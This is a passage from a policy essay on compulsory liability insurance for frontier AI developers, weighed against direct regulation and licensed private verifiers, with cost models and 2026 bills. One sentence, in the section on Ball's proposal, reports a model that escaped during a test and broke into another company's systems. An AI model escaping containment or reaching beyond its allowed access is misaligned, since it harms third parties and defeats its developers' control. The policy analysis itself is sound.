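The law's effect would depend heavily on what it counts as false. If insurers had to pay whenever an estimate proved too low, they would charge heavily for that risk or refuse to sell cover. They could escape liability by not investigating if the law covered only statements they knew to be untrue. A duty to investigate with reasonable care would avoid both problems, though courts would have to decide what counts as a careful assessment of a new model. Disclosure could also reveal security weaknesses to attackers, so the full assessment might have to go to a regulator rather than the public.

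### When the insurer must reassess the risk

Weil would have the insurer reassess a developer in the event of a new frontier training run, the public release of a model's weights, or a model showing capabilities beyond those already evaluated. The existing policy would cover ordinary updates.

The insurer should review a developer's containment plans before training starts, because models can cause harm during internal tests. It should also assess an open release in advance, because a developer cannot recall weights that other people have copied. New capabilities are harder for the insurer to assess promptly, because the developer usually discovers them first. The law would have to require developers to report such discoveries promptly, and perhaps to pause wider deployment until the insurer has responded.

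Open release also creates a problem for yearly policies. Under the bill by Tsalidis, a developer that releases a model's weights is liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm during the next five years. If it releases a model in June and its policy ends in December, a disaster the following March might not be covered. A mandate could require the June policy to pay for any harm from that release within five years. The insurer would then have to set one price for five years of uses that neither it nor the developer could control. It might reasonably refuse, even if it would insure the same model behind the developer's own safeguards.

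### Bills in December 2026

No country appears to require frontier AI developers to insure against the harm their models cause. The United Kingdom does require insurance for self-driving cars, and California requires companies testing them to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own money.

In 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission for a wider law that would require operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance and would cap compensation for death or injury at €2 million. The Commission left compulsory insurance out of its proposed AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

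Weil points to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, but Congress would have to amend it to require insurance as well.

Much of the American debate that autumn was about liability and safety duties:

- Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described senators' discussions about letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.
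- Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, described the CLAIM Act, with which Representative Lori Trahan wants to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.
- Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day.
- Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which sets up a fight over who will pay.

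Stronger liability would help an insurance mandate work, but some lawmakers want to reduce it. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The state senate referred the bill to a committee in February. If Illinois combined this protection with compulsory insurance, insurers would have little reason to ask whether a developer had been merely careless.

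The bill by Tsalidis could be read to cancel developers' liability insurance for the catastrophes the bill covers. It cancels any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a developer for liability under the act. The clause is evidently meant to stop developers from passing their liability to customers, but insurers also promise to indemnify and defend the developers they insure. A state that wanted developers to carry insurance would have to add an exception for it.

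### If insurers refuse

If insurers refused to cover a developer, the consequences would depend on what the law forbids uninsured developers to do. If it stopped them only from starting new training runs, their existing services could continue. If they had to shut those services down too, the hospitals and banks that used them would suffer, so lawmakers would probably allow extra time to find insurance or provide temporary public cover. A refusal would come too late to stop people from using model weights that the developer had already released.

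Weil accepts that some developers may have to slow down or change direction because they can't afford the premium, and considers this the system working as intended. Trout warns that a complete halt for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory". These views are compatible because the reason for a refusal matters. An insurer that covers four developers but rejects a fifth after inspecting it has probably found a problem that the fifth can fix. If insurers reject all five, they may lack capital or be unable to estimate the risk, in which case no developer could get cover by becoming safer.

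If an insurance requirement completely halted frontier AI development, whether it resumed would depend on how much capital insurers had, and that capital could grow without the models becoming any safer. This is a drawback even for someone who might welcome a halt because they think frontier AI is too dangerous to build.

If insurers generally refuse to cover AI developers, Trout proposes a mutual or a joint underwriting association. He also thinks a specialised insurer could price the risk despite the lack of data. According to Trout, nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while the latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000. The insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right. This is encouraging, but AI models change much faster than reactors.

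A mandate with only one insurer would also give that insurer the power to license developers. If the insurer were a mutual, a newcomer would need permission from its competitors. Trout notes that American law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude a company arbitrarily. A newcomer might still struggle to prove that its rivals' safety concerns were only an excuse.

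Lawmakers could let rejected developers appeal to a public body, but that body would need the expertise to judge whether a model was safe enough to insure. Weil's main argument for insurance is that the government would not need this expertise, because it would only set the minimum cover and supervise the insurers. Alternatively, a joint underwriting association could accept every developer and charge dangerous ones more. That would protect newcomers, but insurers could no longer stop a developer that could afford the higher price.

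### Competition, lobbying and safety standards

High premiums could protect the largest developers from competition. Trout estimates that annual premiums would be 6–10% of the policy limit, so $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year. That is about 0.2–0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it could exceed a startup's entire revenue. The price could be higher, since his estimate is for much smaller policies.

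Trout answers that the narrow mandate would apply only to a few companies at the frontier, and that smaller developers could carry less cover if they did less business. This would help most startups, but it could leave a small company with too little cover if it released a powerful model's weights, because thousands of others could use the model while the company earned almost nothing. Tying the required cover to a model's capabilities and how it is released would be safer. Some small companies would then be unable to compete at the frontier, which may be reasonable if they could not pay for the harm they might cause.

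Insurers might also lobby against stronger liability, because it would increase the claims they have to pay. Trout gives three replies:

- Lawyers who represent injured people balance the insurers' lawyers within bar associations.
- Courts often take a defendant's insurance into account, which tends to increase damages.
- A study of the major American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence.

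The study is the best of these replies, but it may not apply to an AI mutual, whose owners would be the companies that owe the damages. Those companies would lobby with both their own money and an insurer's claim to expertise.

Trout himself warns that a single insurer may want to keep safety standards low. In negligence cases, courts often judge a company against the rest of its industry. Suppose one of five developers invents a much better way to contain its models during tests. If courts come to expect this method, the other four will count as negligent until they adopt it, and the insurer will pay for more of their accidents. An insurer that covers all five might therefore help the worst developer catch up but discourage the best one from improving further.

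Trout thinks other incentives could outweigh this one. When insurance is compulsory, insurers do not lose customers as the risk falls, and they can profit if standards rise gradually and predictably. But he considers strict liability a better safeguard, because under it a higher standard would create no new claims against developers that have yet to adopt it.

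## Insurance compared with regulation and licensed auditors

A government that wants outside checks on AI developers could rely on insurers, write and enforce safety rules itself, or license private auditors to examine developers. Liability insurance works through lawsuits, because an insurer loses money only on harm that its customer has to pay for. Comparing it with the other two options therefore starts with the older question of when the law should let victims sue after an accident and when it should set rules in advance.

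### Four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares liability and regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Developers know far more about their models than governments do. This favours liability, which lets developers choose their own precautions. An insurer knows less than each developer but can compare several of them. But it sees only what its customers agree to show, while a law can give a regulator the right to demand test results. Governments may also know things that companies don't, for instance about terrorists' plans.

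Insurance helps most with a developer's limited ability to pay for harm, because it puts the insurer's money at stake as well as the developer's, up to the policy limit. Only rules or taxes can address harm above that limit, since a company can obey a rule or pay a tax on expected harm even if it couldn't afford to cover a disaster.

Insurance does nothing to make victims sue. The family of someone who died after using a chatbot may know whom to blame, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a model helped the attacker. If people copy a model's weights and run them privately, victims may be unable to show whose model caused the harm. An insurer has no reason to charge for harm that nobody can trace, because it expects to pay nothing for it.

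Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that lawsuits use up a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that victims receive. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives a similar figure and compares it with the American scheme for vaccine injuries, in which about 85% of the money reaches victims. But lawsuits cost money only after someone suffers harm, while regulators have to inspect careful companies too. Insurance loses part of this advantage because a good insurer also inspects careful customers. Yearly inspections are affordable for a handful of frontier developers, but not for every business that has a chatbot.

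Shavell concluded that the law mostly gets the choice right. It leaves typical accidents to lawsuits and adds direct rules for serious dangers to health or the environment. By the same test, lawsuits and insurance suit a case like Air Canada's, in which the customer knew what had happened and the company could easily pay. They work much less well when a model helps someone build a biological weapon, because no developer could pay for the harm and investigators might never trace its source.

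### Combining rules with insurance

The law can also use both. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, added the chance of being sued, *q*, to the model of care from earlier. A firm with assets *A* that might cause harm *L* now chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

*x + p(x)·q·min(L, A)*.

If *q* is below one or the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the firm takes too little care. The regulator knows the average risk but not which firms are more dangerous, so it has to set one standard for all of them.

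Suppose an accident at one developer would cause $25 million of harm, and an accident at another would cause $1.225 billion. Each has $225 million in assets. For each, the yearly chance of an accident is 4% divided by its spending on care in millions of dollars, so spending $4 million leaves a 1% chance. The last column adds up both developers' spending on care and the harm they can be expected to cause. (These figures are invented.)

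| Arrangement | Care by safer developer | Care by riskier developer | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | $1m | $7m | $16m |
| One safety rule for both | $5m | $5m | $20m |
| Liability without insurance | $1m | $3m | $21.3m |
| Full insurance, premium depends on care | $1m | $7m | $16m |
| The same, but only one accident in four leads to a claim | $0.5m | $3.5m | $20m |
| The same, plus a rule requiring $1m of care | $1m | $3.5m | $19.5m |

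The single rule makes the safer developer spend too much and lets the riskier one spend too little. Insurance solves the problem completely if every accident leads to a claim. If only one in four does, premiums fall to a quarter of the expected harm and both developers cut their spending. A modest rule then helps, because it stops the safer developer from cutting back, and insurance still makes the riskier one do more than the rule requires.

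Shavell's general result is that using both liability and regulation is usually best, and that regulation can then be looser than it would have to be without liability. If firms have very little money, or hardly anyone sues them, liability adds nothing and regulation alone has to control the risk.

Courts could also raise the damages. If only one accident in four leads to a claim, making the developer pay four times the harm would restore its incentive to prevent accidents. But Shavell notes that American law sometimes forbids insurance against punitive damages. The developer would then have to pay the extra damages itself, and they could deter it only up to the value of its assets.

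The model probably understates what a regulator could do about frontier AI developers. There are so few of them that a regulator could examine each one and set separate conditions for it, as nuclear regulators do. The model fits deployers better, because no agency could learn how each of them uses AI.

### Speed, misuse and the power to forbid

The table adds licensed private auditors, which American bills call independent verification organizations (IVOs).

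| | Insurance | Direct regulation | Licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | New terms at each yearly renewal, but often only after losses | Usually slow to write | Standards can change at any time |
| Expertise | Worth paying for only if policy limits are high | Hard to recruit, but the law can compel access | Specialised, but often recruited from developers |
| Deliberate misuse by users | Matters only if the developer is liable | Rules can require safeguards regardless of liability | Audits can test safeguards |
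| Stopping a dangerous act | Refusal of cover, which binds only if cover is compulsory | A direct ban | Refusal of a certificate, which binds only if the certificate is compulsory |
| Public accountability | Weak | Strongest | Depends on the licensing body |

A government can also write detailed technical rules quickly, so private bodies are not always faster. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes how China turned its 2023 rules on generative AI into numerical tests. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Their models must refuse at least 95% of the questions they should refuse, and no more than 5% of those they should answer. Nobody knows yet how these tests affect the quality or cost of Chinese models.

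Detailed rules can also go out of date quickly. Ball notes that many laws and proposals defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them, a definition that would have missed early reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. He recommends regulating the company rather than the model. An ordinary liability policy already covers the company's whole operation.

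For deliberate misuse, much depends on who is liable. Ball argues that suing AI developers over their customers' misuse makes as little sense as suing the phone company over telephone fraud. He also worries that victims would sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese startup and built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If someone had used it to cause harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, even if it was barely to blame.

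The worry about rich defendants is reasonable, but the comparison with telephones is weaker. Unlike a phone company, which can hardly train its network to refuse fraudulent calls, an AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for suspicious use. Ball himself lists protecting against such requests and monitoring for them among the tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility.

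Only a regulator can forbid something outright. Unless the law required insurance, a developer could release a dangerous model without it. Even a company that wants to keep its insurance might accept losing it for a valuable enough product.

The main objection to letting insurers set safety standards is that they aren't accountable to the public. CSIS acknowledges that it is uncomfortable to give this job to unelected companies that need to consider only their own losses. It replies that the alternative has often been no law, or one that was obsolete by the time it passed. This is a good argument for using insurers where legislators have failed to act, but it doesn't show that insurers' priorities match the public's. For example, an insurer that excludes discrimination claims has no financial reason to check whether a hiring tool is fair.

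Hadfield and Clark see a similar problem with industry standards. The International Organization for Standardization has published a technical report with several statistical measures of bias in AI. The question of which kinds of unequal treatment are acceptable is political and legal, so Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to answer it and leave only the technical methods to private companies.

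### How licensed verifiers would work

In Hadfield and Clark's plan, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each company must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which and can switch later. The regulators compete on cost and convenience, while the licence is supposed to guarantee quality. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a company might satisfy several governments with one set of tests. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

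Their example for frontier AI is biological weapons. The government would set a date after which developers had to hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would decide whether each testing company's methods justified high confidence that attackers could not use a model to help make dangerous toxins. The experts would also define "high confidence" and tighten or clarify the requirement as they learned more.

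A government can compare private regulators by counting car crashes, but not by counting attacks with biological weapons, because there should be none. Its experts have to judge the tests instead, which takes much of the technical knowledge that the plan was supposed to let governments do without. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to hire more experts.

Another advantage of the plan is smaller at the frontier. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but supervising five regulators is no easier than supervising five developers. Hadfield and Clark also warn that regulators could not really compete in a market with only two or three companies to regulate. The plan therefore seems better suited to the many companies that use AI than to the few that build the largest models.

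Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, when he proposed a voluntary version:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that write and publish safety standards.
2. A developer can choose to join one of them, which audits it once a year.
3. Once certified, the developer cannot be sued in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. It loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.
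5. If a private body does its job negligently, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its customers lose their protection.

The protection does not apply to harm from the developer's own use of its models. A developer whose model escaped during a test and broke into another company's systems, as happened to Hugging Face, could still be sued. An insurer would therefore still have a reason to ask about containment, but much less reason to ask how well the developer guards against misuse, because ordinary carelessness about misuse would no longer lead to claims.

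This protection would make it harder for some victims to recover their losses. Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to steal $10 million, and better monitoring would have caught the theft. Unless the developer was grossly negligent, the victims could recover the money only from the criminal. Ball suggests a compromise: the full protection could apply only to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Above that level, courts could presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, or the developer could have no protection at all.

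### From proposal to law

California's SB 813 came closest to Ball's plan. It would have protected developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. Weil reports that the bill, which Fathom backed, failed in the 2026 session.

Connecticut passed a weaker version that year. Under its pilot, the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs, and AI companies can choose whether to have their products verified. According to Fathom, verified companies receive "evidentiary support" if someone sues them. This helps them in court but doesn't make them immune. The Senate amendment that added the pilot also removed a separate "safe harbor program" from the bill (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5*, 2026). The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) then replaced the pilot's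 provisions with substantially similar ones in a second bill, which also became law.

The pilot under the Connecticut law does not begin until July 2027, according to BABL AI, an AI audit firm. Fathom's chief executive was therefore premature in calling the law "the proof of concept the country has been waiting for". A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot and advise whether to make it permanent. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the idea.

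The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, is closer to Hadfield and Clark's plan because it would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. The IVOs would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal officials. A developer could not avoid an audit by giving up a benefit, as it could in Connecticut, but it would still normally choose its own auditor.

### Who loses money when the verifier is wrong

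Weil objects to IVOs mainly because developers would choose and pay the organisations that judge them. A verifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008, and a developer can choose the most lenient one. An insurer, by contrast, loses money on claims if it underestimates the risk.

Suppose a careless developer brings its verifier $5 million a year in profit, and certifying it raises the yearly chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. After such an accident, there would be an even chance that the government revoked the verifier's licence, which is worth $250 million. By certifying the developer, the verifier gives up an expected $1.25 million a year to keep $5 million. An insurer that earned the same profit and had to pay $2 billion for the accident would expect $20 million of extra claims each year. It would have to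 refuse the developer, charge it much more or make it improve. (These figures are invented.)

This advantage depends on how much cover the insurer sells. With a $300 million limit, about what OpenAI reportedly has, the extra claims would come to only $3 million a year. The insurer could ignore the carelessness and still make a profit. Weil concedes that for extreme catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and he would keep public oversight for those risks.

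Developers also choose and pay their insurers, and may prefer the ones that ask the fewest questions, as many buyers of cyber insurance did. Having money at stake makes an insurer less likely to be lenient, but competition can still push it toward leniency.

Supporters of IVOs have several replies to the charge that verifiers would be lenient. Hadfield and Clark expect governments to suspend or revoke the licences of lenient private regulators, and competitors to report one another for cheating. Ball suggests requiring verifiers' staff to sell any shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked for developers off the boards, and limiting how many staff come from the industry. He also expects careful developers to avoid a lenient verifier, because they would lose their legal protection if the verifier lost its licence.

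That last incentive could backfire. If one verifier certified most of the frontier developers, revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, including those that had done nothing wrong, so officials might hesitate to revoke it. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct.

Weil argues that a government able to catch lenient verifiers would hardly need verifiers. This slightly overstates the point, because it is easier to see after an accident that a verifier ignored an obvious fault than to find the fault beforehand. But supervision that works only after accidents offers little protection against a catastrophe.

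Good supervision also costs money. Hadfield and Clark cite the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify much of its own work and had too little funding to supervise it. Similarly, credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. These cases don't show that private verification always fails, but countries that adopt it will have to pay for oversight even in years when nothing goes wrong.

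A liability shield makes the conflict of interest worse. A developer that can be sued has reason to take any precaution that prevents more harm than it costs. Weil points out that a shield removes the reason to take precautions beyond those that earn the certificate. The developer will therefore overlook any danger the standard does not cover.

Trout also prefers insurance to newer schemes of private governance. He argues that insurers are established companies that governments already know how to regulate, so the alternatives seem to needlessly recreate an existing system. Governments know how to check whether an insurer can pay its claims, but checking whether it understands frontier AI takes a different skill, which state insurance regulators have had little reason to learn.

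### Rules in advance, and the danger of waiting

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude from the record of cyber insurance that only rules set in advance are likely to change how companies test and protect their AI systems. They expect regulators to make mistakes, and accept that AI will be hard to regulate for many of the same reasons that it is hard to insure. But they would still start regulating soon, by requiring companies to report the harm their AI causes and to carry out audits and tests.

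Schwarcz and Wolff's strongest evidence against waiting for insurers is the delay in cybersecurity law. Officials looked to insurers to collect data on cyberattacks, and Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks to the government until a decade later, in 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff fear another lost decade if governments wait for insurers to make AI safe.

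This is the worry that insurance crowds out regulation. Legislators who believe that insurers are dealing with a problem may feel less pressure to act. CSIS instead interprets the same history as insurers filling a gap left by Congress, which had debated cybersecurity laws since the mid-1990s and passed only narrow ones. Neither account shows what Congress would have done without cyber insurance. Optimism about insurers may have delayed the reporting law, or it may have been an excuse for a Congress that would not have acted anyway.

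Crowding out is easier to see when a law replaces one instrument with another. SB 813 would have substituted certificates for some lawsuits, leaving insurers with fewer claims to cover. Legislators could also put pressure on private regulators. Hadfield and Clark warn that after a serious accident, legislators might start dictating technical details to them. Companies that expected this would have less reason to cooperate with private regulators.

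California has begun to set rules in advance with SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill that relied more on liability. Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 limits financial penalties to $1 million. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much in under eight minutes. A company that might have to pay for a serious accident has far more at stake, so liability and insurance could still add a good deal to such a law.

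### What each instrument can supply to the others

A law could require written incident reports, which lawyers and insurers would prefer to avoid. Schwarcz and Wolff think data on AI incidents will probably improve only if regulators demand it. Insurers could then use the data to set prices, much as Michigan's fuel tank insurers relied on mandatory leak reports.

Clear rules can also make lawsuits more predictable. If the law requires a developer to keep dangerous tests off the public internet, a victim who can show that the developer broke this rule has a much better chance of proving carelessness. In Shavell's model, this raises *q*, so the insurer's expected claims move closer to the actual harm. The insurer also knows what to check before it sells the policy.

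Insurers and verifiers could divide the work. In a report sponsored by Fathom, CSIS calls for governments to license IVOs so that insurers can find out which safeguards their customers have. Weil suggests that insurers could hire independent firms to evaluate developers. The evaluators would then work for a company that loses money if they are wrong, which would remove much of the conflict of interest. It would therefore matter a great deal whether the insurer or the developer chose the firm, even if the tests were the same.

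Ball notes that competing developers might break antitrust law by sharing safety information directly, and that a third party could pass it between them. A verifier could do this, and so could an insurer that covered several developers.

The instruments can also interfere with one another. If a certificate like Connecticut's makes it easier for a company to win in court, insurers would have a reason to charge certified companies less, even if those companies caused just as much harm. The discount would look like a reward for safety but would reflect fewer successful lawsuits. Connecticut's evaluators could check for this by comparing both harmful incidents and court cases at certified and uncertified companies.

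Governments may also promote insurance for reasons other than safety. Companies will try new technology sooner if someone else bears part of the risk, and CSIS describes how China uses insurance policy to speed up AI adoption. It reports that in 2026 the Chinese government announced measures to make AI insurance for businesses more available, affordable and effective.

Affordable insurance does not by itself make AI safer. If insurers charge less to companies that test their systems, China could get faster adoption and fewer accidents, but if the state pushes premiums down for everyone, companies will use more AI and have less reason to be careful with it. The United States could make the same mistake, since CSIS also wants insurance to speed up American adoption.
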